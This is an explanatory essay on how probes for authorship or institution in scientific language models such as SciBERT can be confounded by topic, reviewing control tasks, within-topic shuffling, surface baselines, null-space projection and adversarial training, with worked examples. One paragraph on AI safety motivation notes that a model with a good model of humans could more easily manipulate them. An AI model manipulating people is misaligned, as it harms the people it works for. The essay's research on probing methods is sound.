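# Separating author and institution signals from topic when probing scientific models

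## Why a probe for authors may only be decoding topic

Probing tests what information a neural network holds about its inputs. A researcher runs inputs through the network, saves the vectors it computes along the way, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the inputs from those vectors alone. If the probe does well on inputs outside its training set, the vectors must contain information related to the property.

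A probe on a model of scientific papers might be trained to predict a paper's author or laboratory. A high score doesn't necessarily show that the model has learned something about the people behind the science, because scientists and laboratories specialise. A classifier that can tell protein folding from graph theory can tell many scientists apart, even if the vectors encode nothing else about them. This correlation of subject, method and dataset with author or institution is the topic confound. A similar problem arises with molecules, engineered DNA and tissue images, which also come from laboratories with their own habits.

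### Representations and linear probes

SciBERT (Beltagy, Lo and Cohan, 2019) is a typical text model for this purpose. It has the architecture of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and was trained on the full texts of 1.14 million papers, 82% of them biomedical and 18% from computer science. It was trained to predict missing words and to tell whether one sentence followed another, without any author labels.

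For any text, the trained model computes a vector for every word or piece of a word, at each of its layers. To get one vector for a whole abstract, researchers commonly take the last-layer vector of a marker that stands at the start of the text. In SciBERT that vector has 768 numbers, and it serves as the representation of the paper. A linear probe for two authors is then just a weighted sum, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

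p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the representation, w is a list of 768 weights, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the paper is by one author rather than the other. Training adjusts the 769 numbers in w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. Geometrically, it fits a flat boundary between the two authors' papers in the space of representations.

The term "linear classifier probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Many researchers prefer linear probes because a more flexible classifier could learn much of the task itself. Even a linear probe can learn something by itself, and researchers use control tasks, which have deliberately uninformative labels, to measure this. A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the property. As Belinkov pointed out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the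 probe and the model are trained separately. The probe's success is a correlation between the representation and the property, and the property may play no part in the model's own predictions.

One reason to look for information about people in a scientific model comes from AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) called for more work on advanced AI systems that don't model human preferences or human thinking. If people like a design from such a system, their approval is better evidence that the design is good, because the system didn't know what people tend to approve. A good psychological model of humans would also make manipulation easier. An AI that knows only science is an obvious candidate for such a system, but Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that even abstract tasks leak some information about the people who set them, and a corpus of papers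 presumably leaks much more. A probe for authors is a narrow test for this leak, since a model could recognise whose paper it is reading and still be far from predicting what that person wants or could be talked into.

### How easily a probe finds the topic

Topic is one of the easiest things to decode from a text model. In *Density, asymmetry and citation dynamics in scientific literature*, a study of citation rates, Imel and Hafen (2025) trained a logistic regression to predict a paper's field from the vector of its abstract, as a sanity check on their data. With nine fields and a fifth of the papers held out for testing, accuracy was 0.95 on SciBERT vectors and 0.98 on plain word counts, so the field can be predicted from an abstract's words without a language model.

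These figures probably make the method look slightly better than it is. To build each field's sample, Imel and Hafen picked a random paper and added others in order of their SciBERT similarity to it, so each field formed a fairly compact cluster. Their averaged word vectors scored 1.0, but they had trained a separate word-vector model for each field, and the classifier may only have been telling the nine models apart. This is a small example of the problem with author probes, where something irrelevant can reveal the label.

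In a harder test, Beltagy and colleagues had SciBERT assign papers to one of seven fields, including geography, economics and psychology, from the title alone. It scored lower, at about 65 out of 100 (macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the fields), where random guessing would get about 14. Ordinary BERT did nearly as well. So a few words are enough to narrow down a paper's field, even for a model with no special scientific training.

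There is also some evidence that the language model, and not only the probe, contributes to recovering topics. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) generated five artificial corpora, each from its own set of topics, and trained two kinds of language model on each corpus. Probes then tried to recover the topic mixtures of all five corpora from every model. If the vectors only gave each word its own code and the probe inferred the topics from those codes, a model should do as well on another corpus as on its own. One kind of model did much better on its own corpus, and the other, BERT, showed the same pattern more weakly.

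Fields are broad, so two authors a probe should tell apart may well share one. Narrower topics are more closely tied to particular people. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) presents a statistical model of 1,740 papers by 2,037 authors from NIPS, a machine learning conference, published between 1987 and 1999. The model gives the likely words and likely authors for each topic. The likely authors for reinforcement learning include Singh, Barto and Sutton, who were well known for work on it. Another topic consists of words common in papers from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, and its likely authors are mostly Hinton and his former students and postdocs. A probe that picked out this group's papers might be detecting the subject or the laboratory, and the two are hard to separate in that corpus.

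### What "author signal" could mean

Before anyone controls for topic it has to be clear what the control should leave standing, and "author signal" is an ambiguous phrase.

An author signal can mean writing style, the habits of expression that a person keeps from one subject to the next. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) used the usual rough division of vocabulary, in which content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives, most adverbs) carry the subject and function words such as prepositions, pronouns and auxiliaries carry much of the style. When they masked the content words in the training data, close to half of all words, their models became only slightly worse at finding other texts by the same author. So there is an author signal besides topic, at least in Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction. It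 is likely to be harder to find in scientific papers, which have several authors and follow fixed conventions. Wang and colleagues also doubted that anyone can remove all the content from a text and keep its style, so whatever a researcher isolates as style probably still contains a little topic.

An author signal can also mean a scientist's habits in choosing and framing problems, such as which questions they think are worth a year's work, which organism or dataset they use, and whether they present a result as a new method or as a correction of someone else's. These habits are as much the scientist's own as their phrasing is, but they are expressed through the topic.

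An author signal can also mean knowledge of a named person, where the model has stored a link between a name and a body of work and can produce the name without labelled examples. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 34 language-processing papers that appeared after the training cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Given five keywords on a paper's topic and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, the model named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text and the direct question of who wrote it. Recognition of a person cannot account for the whole gap between 12% and 76%, because five keywords describe a topic only roughly and the question changed along with the input. Still, the topic keywords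 alone were not enough to identify an author for most of these papers.

A probe alone cannot show that a model has learned about particular authors. The names come from the probe's training labels, so it could separate two authors even if the model had never processed their writing before.

The right control depends on which of these meanings the researcher intends. For a question about style, the researcher should hold topic fixed. If the concern is whether someone could identify people from the representation by any means, including topic, the uncontrolled score is the relevant one. For a question about scientific taste, a strict topic control would remove part of the signal, because topic choice is partly a trait of the author. Researchers can't use a statistical procedure to decide afterwards whether topic choice should have counted.

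### Splitting the information in two

Suppose Ito and Weber have written 100 papers each. Ito has 90 on topic 1 and 10 on topic 2, and Weber has 10 on topic 1 and 90 on topic 2. A probe that detects only topic will assign every paper on topic 1 to Ito and every paper on topic 2 to Weber, and it will be right 90% of the time. Testing it on new papers will not reveal that it relies on topic, because the new papers follow the same pattern. Comparing it with a probe trained on shuffled author names will not reveal this either, because shuffling also breaks the link between author and topic. But if the probe has to match two papers on the same topic, one by each author, to their authors, it can only guess, and its accuracy drops to 50%.

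The example also works in bits. With equal numbers of papers, the identity of the author is worth exactly 1 bit, the answer to one fair yes-or-no question. Once the topic is known the odds are 9 to 1, and the uncertainty left over is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

So topic supplies 0.53 of the 1 bit. In general, write A for the author, T for the topic and H for the representation. The mutual information I(A;H) is the average number of bits by which H reduces the uncertainty about A, and I(A;H|T) is the same reduction for someone who knows the topic already. Then

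I(A;H) = I(A;T) + I(A;H|T).

The left side is the information an ideal probe for authors would find. On the right, the first term is the part that topic alone would give, and the second is the author signal in the narrow sense, which is the information about the author that remains once the topic is known. The second term becomes the institution signal if we replace authors with laboratories or universities.

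The equation follows from writing the information that H and T together give about A in two ways. It equals I(A;T) + I(A;H|T) if the topic is learned first, and I(A;H) + I(A;T|H) if the representation is learned first. When the topic can be read from the representation without error, learning it second adds nothing, so I(A;T|H) is zero and I(A;H) = I(A;T) + I(A;H|T). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) gives the same identity for a linguistic case, with a property of a word in place of the author, the sentence in place of the representation, and the word itself in place of the topic.

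For Ito and Weber, the second term is at most 0.47 bits. Suppose a style cue, such as a habit of phrasing, also points to the right author in 80% of papers, whatever the topic.

| The representation contains | Accuracy on all papers | Accuracy on same-topic pairs | Information about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| topic only | 90% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| style cue only | 80% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| topic and style cue | 90% | 80% | 0.64 bits |

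In the last row, adding a real author signal does not improve overall accuracy. The topic already favours one author by 9 to 1, and the author cue shifts those odds by only a factor of 4, so the best guess never changes. A researcher who found that the probe and topic alone both scored 90% might wrongly conclude that there was no author signal, but the same-topic pairs show that there is one.

Another natural procedure, subtracting a topic baseline's score from the probe's score, fails on the row for style alone. It gives 80 minus 90, or minus 10 points, for a representation that contains only author signal. The equation does not justify the subtraction here, because the topic cannot be decoded from the representation. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed a remedy for problems of this type. One probe gets the baseline information, in this case the topic,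 and a second gets both the topic and the representation. The difference between their scores is what the representation adds. This difference depends on the scoring method. With accuracy, it would again be zero for Ito and Weber. With the log-loss that Hewitt and colleagues used, which takes account of the probabilities a probe assigns and not only its best guess, it would be about 0.10 bits. In their own experiments on the language model ELMo, information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between two layers when measured by simple subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with conditioning.

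Such probes estimate how much information a given family of classifiers, such as linear ones, can extract, which is how Hewitt and colleagues define their quantity. This differs from mutual information. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but it is useless to anyone without the key. Likewise, a representation can never contain more information about the author than the paper it was computed from, and a model can only put that information into a form that a simple classifier can use. A linear probe may miss a topic or a style that a more complex one would find, so real scores will follow the equation only roughly.

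The split also depends on how finely we define T. If Ito and Weber both work in machine learning and T is the field, T doesn't help identify which of them wrote a paper, and the differences between their specialities fall into the second term, where they are mistaken for author signal. The baseline comparison in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) takes the wrong answer from other authors in the same scholarly domain, which rules out the field as an explanation but not the narrower subject. Finer topics move information from the second term to the first. If every paper had its own topic, the topic would identify the author completely and the author signal would be zero by definition.

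## Control tasks, shuffled labels and surface baselines

Part of a probe's score may come from memorising its training examples. Control tasks measure this, so they are an obvious check for an author probe. They don't control for topic, though some methods derived from them do.

### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence to one of 45 categories, such as adjective or plural noun. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly chose a category for each distinct word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. The random categories had about the same frequencies as the real ones, so always guessing the most common category would be about equally accurate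 on both tasks.

A control task assigns each word a category at random, so a probe can do well only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising that word's category. It can only guess the categories of words absent from the training data, so its best possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus some correct guesses. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

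On the first layer of ELMo, Hewitt and Liang got these accuracies, in per cent:

| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A probe with a large hidden layer scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its extra flexibility went almost entirely into memorising. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the usual way to restrain a probe, but it made both multilayer probes slightly less selective. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units worked much better and barely lowered the score on the real task.

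Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and fall back on its usual category. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3, nearly as high as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. From accuracy alone, one might have concluded that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

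### An objection from prompting

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, questioned what the control score measures. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to do the probing task itself, without a separate classifier. The input was the sentence followed by the word to classify, and the model predicted the category as the next word. They placed 200 trainable vectors, which act as an instruction, before the input and trained only those.

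Li and colleagues repeated the tagging task on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights to see how much this method could learn by itself. The prompt got 13.14% of the categories right, barely more than the 12.58% from always choosing the most common one. A linear probe got 38.84% and a multilayer probe 47.89%. On the trained GPT-2, the prompt did best of the three, at 94.28%. It therefore seemed to extract more information from the trained model than either probe did, while memorising less of the task.

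The control task gave the opposite ranking. With words assigned to random categories, the prompt scored 74.48% on the trained model, which left a selectivity of 19.80. The multilayer probe had a selectivity of 24.43 and the linear probe 40.81. Li and colleagues then ran the control task on the random model. The prompt's score fell to 7.66%, and the scores of the other two probes fell to 45.71% and 35.76%. They concluded that the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe, because changing the model should otherwise have made no difference.

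They are right, but the point damages selectivity less than it might seem. Hewitt and Liang already noted that a probe must work out from each vector which word it stands for, and their explanation of the ELMo layers relies on this. Drawing the assignments at random ensures that the model has not learned them, but the words may still be easy to recognise. Selectivity can therefore fall because a model encodes words more clearly, which makes comparisons between models or layers hard to interpret. Two classifiers on the same representation are still comparable, so the contrast between 26.0 and 4.5 stands.

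The prompt is a harder case, because it works through every layer of GPT-2 and can use the model's own ability to link words with labels. It learned almost nothing on either task with the random model, but this is weak evidence that it memorises little, because Li and colleagues suggest that noise in an untrained network may keep the prompt from training properly. With the trained model, it got nearly three quarters of the random categories right, so it evidently could memorise.

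### Why a probe that reads topic is highly selective

Words recur in a corpus, but each paper normally appears only once, so if each paper had a random label, a probe would learn nothing in training that helps on test papers. The simplest author version of the control, shuffling the names across all papers, therefore leaves every probe at chance on new papers, however much it has memorised about the training papers. Selectivity is then only the amount by which the probe's score on the real labels exceeds chance.

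Selectivity can be higher for a representation with no author signal than for one with it. Ito and Weber each wrote 90% of the papers on their own topic, so a representation that contains only topic gives 90% accuracy with the real names and 50% with shuffled ones, a selectivity of 40 points. A representation that contains only the style cue gives 80% accuracy with the real names and a selectivity of 30 points.

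The control task was designed to separate what a probe memorises from what it finds in the representation. Topic is in the representation, so the control task can't rule out that an author probe relies on it. A smaller probe can't rule this out either, because topic is so easy to decode that a linear probe with few dimensions will still find it. Restricting the probe may even favour topic if the author's habits are the weaker signal.

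### Random labels and shuffling within a nuisance

A control for topic has to tie the artificial labels to topic, as Hewitt and Liang tied theirs to words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tied labels to position in a text in two ways, and both methods can be applied to authors.

They used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They copied the model's internal state at each word of these steps into a second run, in which the same model had to answer the same question directly, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied state and tested it on questions outside its training set. Over 25 reasoning tasks, the probe's mean AUROC was 0.836 at layer 29 of LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open model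 from Meta.

States from early in the chain gave correct answers more often than later ones. The probe might have been estimating the position of a state and predicting the success rate there. To check this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained further probes on altered labels:

- In the "origin control", every position got one fixed random label, which all states at that position shared. A probe can solve this only by recovering the position. The mean AUROC was 0.615, for a selectivity of 0.221.
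- In the "within-position control", they shuffled the real outcomes among the states at the same position. Each position kept its success rate, but the link to the individual question was gone. The mean AUROC was 0.552, for a selectivity of 0.284.

Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, gave similar results, with a probe AUROC of 0.796 and selectivities of 0.197 and 0.263. Its probe failed on one task, about judgements of causation, with an AUROC of 0.524 and selectivities of −0.021 and 0.042.

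The shuffle within positions is the more convincing control. It keeps the success rate at each position the same, so a probe that detects only position should do as well on the shuffled outcomes as on the real ones. Position therefore can't explain the drop from 0.836 to 0.552, but some other irrelevant feature could. Some questions may be easier to rescue than others, and the shuffle also separates outcomes from their questions, so a probe that recognised easy questions would also score lower on the shuffled outcomes and pass this test.

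For authors, topic takes the place of position. The origin control now gives all papers on a topic the same random author name, and the within-position control shuffles the real names among papers on the same topic. The table gives the AUROC of an ideal probe on both controls for Ito and Weber. The column for one random name per topic assumes that the two topics drew different names.

| The representation contains | Real names | Names shuffled across all papers | One random name per topic | Names shuffled within each topic |
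|---|---|---|---|---|
| topic only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| style cue only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| topic and style cue | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Assigning one random name to each topic is a good way to check how clearly the representation reveals topic, but the probe's score on those names is a poor baseline to subtract. The random names follow topic perfectly and the real authors follow it only 9 times in 10, so the difference is negative even in the last row, where there is a real author signal. In the chain-of-thought study, the difference was positive because a linear probe recovered position rather poorly.

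Shuffling names within topics gives the right answer in each row. Real and shuffled names score the same with topic alone, and real names score higher when the style cue is included. The size of the gap means little, however, since the same cue produces a gap of 0.11 by itself and 0.05 alongside topic. This is partly because style also predicts topic. Ito wrote most of the papers on topic 1, so Ito's phrasing appears in 74% of them (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and a probe can use it to predict even the shuffled names. Accuracy would again fail to show the author signal in the last row, because it is 90% for both real and shuffled names.

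Researchers can turn this into a significance test by shuffling the names within topics many times, training a new probe on each version, and counting how often it matches the score for the real names. If the representation contains no information about the author beyond topic, the real names are equivalent to another shuffle, so their score should rarely stand out. In the notation of the previous section, the null hypothesis is that I(A;H|T) is zero.

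The test needs topics on which both authors have written. If only one has written on a topic, the shuffle changes nothing there. If Ito and Weber share no topics, the control score always equals the real one and the test has no power. The test also assumes that papers on a topic are interchangeable apart from their authors. If Ito's papers on topic 1 are all ten years older than Weber's, or all use one dataset, a probe can pass by detecting the date or the dataset. The topics also have to be narrow, or the authors' specialities will again look like author signal.

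### Surface baselines

A surface baseline keeps the real labels and replaces the representation with simple features of the input, such as word counts. It can quickly show that a comparison is unsuitable for probing. Braun (2026) used one in *Excess Separability* to test whether probes can detect that a language model has seen a benchmark's questions in training. Such a probe has to separate texts the model saw in training from texts it did not, and any other difference between the two sets will also help the probe.

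Braun's baseline combined character sequences, counts such as text length and the share of digits, the average of the model's input word vectors, and summaries of how predictable each text is to an independent language model. Only the word vectors come from the model under audit, and they contain nothing the model computes from a text. On WikiMIA, a common benchmark for this purpose, the baseline reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. The texts in WikiMIA's two sets date from different periods, so they differ in subject and vocabulary. On samples from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, the same baseline scored between 0.490 and 0.521. Braun's procedure allows no conclusion about a probe that succeeds on WikiMIA, because that success could come entirely from differences between the texts. The same applies to an author probe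 on Ito and Weber's full set of papers.

Subtracting the baseline's score and reporting the excess failed for Ito and Weber, and Braun found a further problem with this method in simulations. The simulated sets differed only on the surface, so a sound test should have raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate was 3% with a baseline of 96 features, the same number as in the simulated representation, but 53% with 400 features and 98.8% with 1,200. Adding features weakened the baseline because a classifier has to find the relevant direction in a larger space from the same few hundred texts. The baseline's accuracy dropped from 0.652 to 0.570, which made the probe appear to have found information beyond the surface differences.

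These were simulations in a single-author preprint, but the mechanism is general, and author probes seem especially vulnerable to it. A word-count baseline can lose to SciBERT for purely statistical reasons, because it may have tens of thousands of features, against 768 for SciBERT, and few scientists have written more than a few hundred papers.

Braun's own solution was to compare a probe's accuracy across layers, using weights that add up to zero so that any constant baseline cancels out. This measures where in the network the probe separates the sets, rather than how well it separates them. The answer also depends on how surface differences alone vary from layer to layer, and Braun's estimate of that variation was very noisy. One result looked significant, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, but its p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun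 allowed for the noise.

Braun also proposed a simpler check, which is to split the texts the model had not seen into two random halves and run the whole procedure on them to confirm that it finds nothing. A researcher can apply this directly to an author probe by randomly assigning Ito's papers to two pretend authors. If a probe can tell the pretend authors apart on new papers, the procedure contains a mistake.

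A surface baseline can also match the probe when topic plays no part. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained linear probes on several open language models to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. This is a coarser question than which person wrote it, but the design is good. Each human text was grouped with its AI counterparts on the same subject, and cross-validation held out whole groups, so a probe couldn't benefit from recognising a subject. With labels shuffled within the groups, the probes' mean AUROC was 0.50.

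The hardest texts were chat messages cut to 25 words. Laubrock reported scores as d′, a measure from signal detection theory that is 0 at chance:

| Classifier for the short chats | d′ | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on internal activations (median over models) | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| Probe on averaged input word vectors | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| Single words and word pairs | 1.73 | 0.89 |

On newspaper articles and textbook summaries, which are longer, the word classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 and the probes did nearly as well. The information was already in the words, and the deeper layers had not made it easier for a linear classifier to find. Braun's bias can't explain this result, because it would have put the word classifier at a disadvantage, since that classifier has far more features than a chat corpus has texts.

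The probes could still detect authorship, because the matched groups ruled out subject and left a real difference between human and AI writing. Laubrock's baseline shows that the models added little beyond the text itself. For an author probe, too, a surface baseline measures what the model adds to the text, but it doesn't separate author from topic, because word counts contain both. A model might also beat word counts only because it recognises topics better, for instance by treating synonyms alike, so even a clear win over the baseline doesn't rule out topic as a confound.

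### Comparing seen and unseen topics

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, tested reliance on topic by changing the topic between training and test. They sorted sentences into topics with latent semantic indexing, a method that groups texts by the words they share, and trained a probe on four fifths of the sentences from one topic. The probe's accuracy on the remaining fifth is the seen-topic score, and its accuracy on sentences from the other topics is the unseen-topic score. They repeated this for each topic and each held-out fifth, using ten topic models with between 5 and 50 topics so that the result didn't depend on one choice of topics. If the seen-topic score is much higher, they take topic to be important for the task.

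To validate the method, they had the probe detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. Topic should be useless for this task because a swap leaves the set of words unchanged. The method behaved as they expected. They were mainly interested in idioms, and had the probe decide whether an expression such as "blow the whistle" was meant idiomatically or literally in 2,566 English sentences. They compared BERT and its successor RoBERTa with averaged GloVe vectors, which assign each word a fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with, and with random vectors, to check what the probe could learn on its own.

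Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher concluded that BERT and RoBERTa encode both topic and other information in their intermediate layers, but rely mainly on topic to recognise idioms. Over a wider range of tasks, those that depended little on topic were also relatively hard for these models. This fits the suspicion that a probe will use topic wherever it helps. Their GloVe baseline couldn't serve as a topic-only baseline when probing for authors, because it averages over all the words in a text, including the prepositions and pronouns that carry much of a person's style.

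For Ito and Weber, the method would train a probe on papers about topic 1 and test it on new papers about topics 1 and 2. Accuracy would be misleading here. If the representation contained only topic, the probe would attribute every paper to Ito, because Ito wrote 90% of its training papers, and it would score 90% on topic 1 and 10% on topic 2. That drop would reflect only the two authors' different shares of each topic, though it would look like strong reliance on topic. By AUROC, the same probe is at chance on both topics, while a pure style cue gives 0.80 on both. Neither case shows a gap between topics, so both scores have to be considered as well as the difference between them.

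A gap in AUROC can come from narrower subject matter, such as a dataset that Ito uses only for work on topic 1. But authorship cues can also change from one kind of text to another. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper articles to the chats, AUROC fell to about 0.37 for Google's Gemma 3 models, which is worse than chance. Probes trained on the chats and applied to the articles scored between about 0.60 and 0.73. Subject matter could not have helped these probes within either corpus, so the drop doesn't show that they relied on it. Properties that marked AI writing in the articles apparently marked human writing in the chats. Similarly, an author probe that fails on a new topic may have relied on topic, or the author may write differently on the new topic.

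## When a probe reads a correlated feature, and attempts to remove topic

The checks in the previous section leave the representation unchanged. Researchers have also tried to remove an unwanted property, such as topic, from the representation and then test what a classifier can still do. Several of their methods use a probe to find the property, but that probe may also read a correlated feature, which is the problem the methods are meant to solve.

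### Probing for a feature that is missing

In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained a probe to find a feature that the representation did not contain. They generated sentences that differed in length and in whether they contained a number word, such as "fifteen". They trained a small network to detect the number words using only sentences with the same length label, so length could not help it with this task. They then trained the probe to predict the length label from the network's vectors.

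The probe's accuracy depended on κ, the share of sentences in which the two labels agreed. At κ = 0.5, where the labels are unrelated, the probe got about 50% right. This confirms that length was missing, or at least that the probe couldn't detect it. Accuracy rose with κ because the number words became a better guide to length. The language model RoBERTa gave a similar result on pairs of sentences, where the model had to detect contradictions and the probe had to detect words like "nobody" and "never". For Ito and Weber, κ is the share of papers on an author's usual topic, which is 0.9.

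Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that a probe can still use topic even when the representation has a perfectly good author feature. Their proof is for max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if the classes are separable and training goes on long enough.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first is an author feature, positive for Ito and negative for Weber, and the second is a topic feature, positive for topic 1 and negative for topic 2. Ito's papers are at (1, 1) on topic 1 and (3, −1) on topic 2, and Weber's are at (−1, −1) on topic 2 and (−3, 1) on topic 1. A probe that uses only the author feature classifies every paper correctly, and the nearest papers are 1 from the boundary. A probe that gives both features equal weight also classifies every paper correctly,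 but every paper is now 1.41 from the boundary. Max-margin training therefore produces equal weights. Accuracy is 100% either way, so it doesn't show that the probe relies on topic.

The proof requires topic to point to the right author on the papers closest to the boundary. In practice, some of the unusual papers would probably be among them, and then the proof wouldn't apply. But the model is unlikely to have a perfect author feature, and with an imperfect one, topic usually makes the probe more accurate or more confident, so the probe will learn to use topic anyway.

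To measure this reliance, Kumar, Tan and Sharma looked at the minority of examples that break the correlation, in this case Ito's papers on topic 2 and Weber's on topic 1. Their spuriousness score is

|1 − (accuracy of the probe on the minority) / (accuracy of a clean probe on the minority)|,

where the clean probe comes from training data with only one topic. A probe that reads only topic gets every minority paper wrong and scores 1. So does the best probe for topic and the style cue together, whose guesses also follow topic, so a high score doesn't mean that there is no author signal.

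### Deleting what a probe has found

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear probe to predict the unwanted property, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe can predict the property. If the probe uses a mixture of features, INLP deletes that mixture.

This could also affect topic removal. If we swap the two features in the example, the topic feature has size 3 on the unusual papers and the author feature always has size 1. A topic probe now gives both features equal weight, so INLP deletes their sum and leaves only their difference, author minus topic. This difference is 0 for all the usual papers, which are 90% of the total, so neither their authors nor their topics can be told apart. It is 4 for Ito's papers on topic 2 and −4 for Weber's papers on topic 1, so the topics of these papers can still be told apart easily. One step has removed most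 of the author information but left some of the topic information.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma ran INLP on classifiers that didn't use the unwanted property, so a sound method should have left them unchanged. On the generated sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every κ, and faster when κ was higher. The contradiction classifier also fell to chance at every κ above 0.5, and two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. At κ = 0.8, by the time accuracy started to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability of a number word by about 25 points, more than before the removal.

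If an author probe stops working after INLP removes topic, the probe may have relied on topic, or INLP may have removed the author signal too. The failure alone therefore doesn't show that the probe relied on topic, although removal experiments are often interpreted that way.

### Native languages and the names of countries

A different approach is to train the encoder, the part of the model that computes the representation, so that a probe for topic fails. *Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019) tried this on native language identification, where a classifier predicts a writer's first language from a text in English. This is close to the author problem because the classifier is supposed to pick up habits of writing but can use topic instead, for example when Swedes write about Sweden.

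One dataset used by Kumar, Wintner and colleagues consisted of Reddit posts by speakers of ten languages. An ordinary neural classifier trained on posts from forums about Europe identified the writer's language in 52.5% of new posts from those forums but only 25.7% of posts from other forums. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The words most typical of each language's speakers were mainly names of places, peoples and politicians. When the researchers masked the top 20 words in the test posts, accuracy in the Europe forums fell to 32.8%.

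They had no topic labels, so they had to construct the confound from the texts. For each word and each language, they computed a log-odds score, which is high if speakers of that language use the word unusually often. They turned these scores into word probabilities for each language. For each post, they then multiplied the probabilities of its words under each language and rescaled the ten products so that they summed to 1. A post about Stockholm gets most of its weight on Swedish. Training then had three stages:

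1. The encoder and the language classifier learn to predict the native language.
2. With the encoder fixed, a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the ten confound numbers from the representation.
3. With the adversary fixed, the encoder and the language classifier continue to train on native language, but the encoder must also make the adversary give every language the same weight, one tenth.

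Stages 2 and 3 alternate. At first this didn't work, because a newly trained adversary could recover the confound after each round. The encoder had only re-encoded the information in a form the old adversary couldn't detect. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues therefore kept all the earlier adversaries and picked one at random at each step of stage 3, which makes it harder for the encoder to retain the confound undetected.

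They also tested the method on essays from TOEFL, an English exam, by speakers of eleven languages. There, "new topic" means an essay prompt absent from training, averaged over eight prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | TOEFL, known prompts | TOEFL, new prompt | Reddit, Europe forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
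| Adversaries with log-odds confound | 61.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 22.9 |
| Adversaries with topic-model confound | 59.1 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7 | 13.6 | 22.5 | 15.7 |
| Function words, grammar, sentence length | 55.3 | 50.9 | 21.2 | 18.5 |

Gradient reversal, the usual way to train against an adversary, updates the encoder and the adversary at the same time, and here it barely worked.

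On the essays, the new adversarial method gained 2.1 points on unfamiliar prompts and lost almost nothing on familiar ones. On Reddit it did worse than ordinary training even in the other forums, where it should have helped, though those forums also contain the confound. When the top 20 words were masked there, the ordinary classifier lost 4.7 points and the adversarial one only 1.3, leaving them at 21.0% and 21.6%. With 200 words masked, the adversarial classifier led by 1.7 points. It relied less on these words, but this improved its recognition of native languages only slightly. In the Europe forums it still lost 10 points when the top 20 words were masked, and the words that most affected its predictions included "greece", "romania" and "finland" alongside prepositions and articles.

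The log-odds confound would be risky to use with scientific authors. It is essentially a guess at the label from vocabulary, so it treats every word typical of a group as topic. The top words include "also" for German speakers and "imho" for Polish speakers, which look more like habits than subjects. If the labels were authors, Ito's favourite phrases would become part of the confound, and training would remove them.

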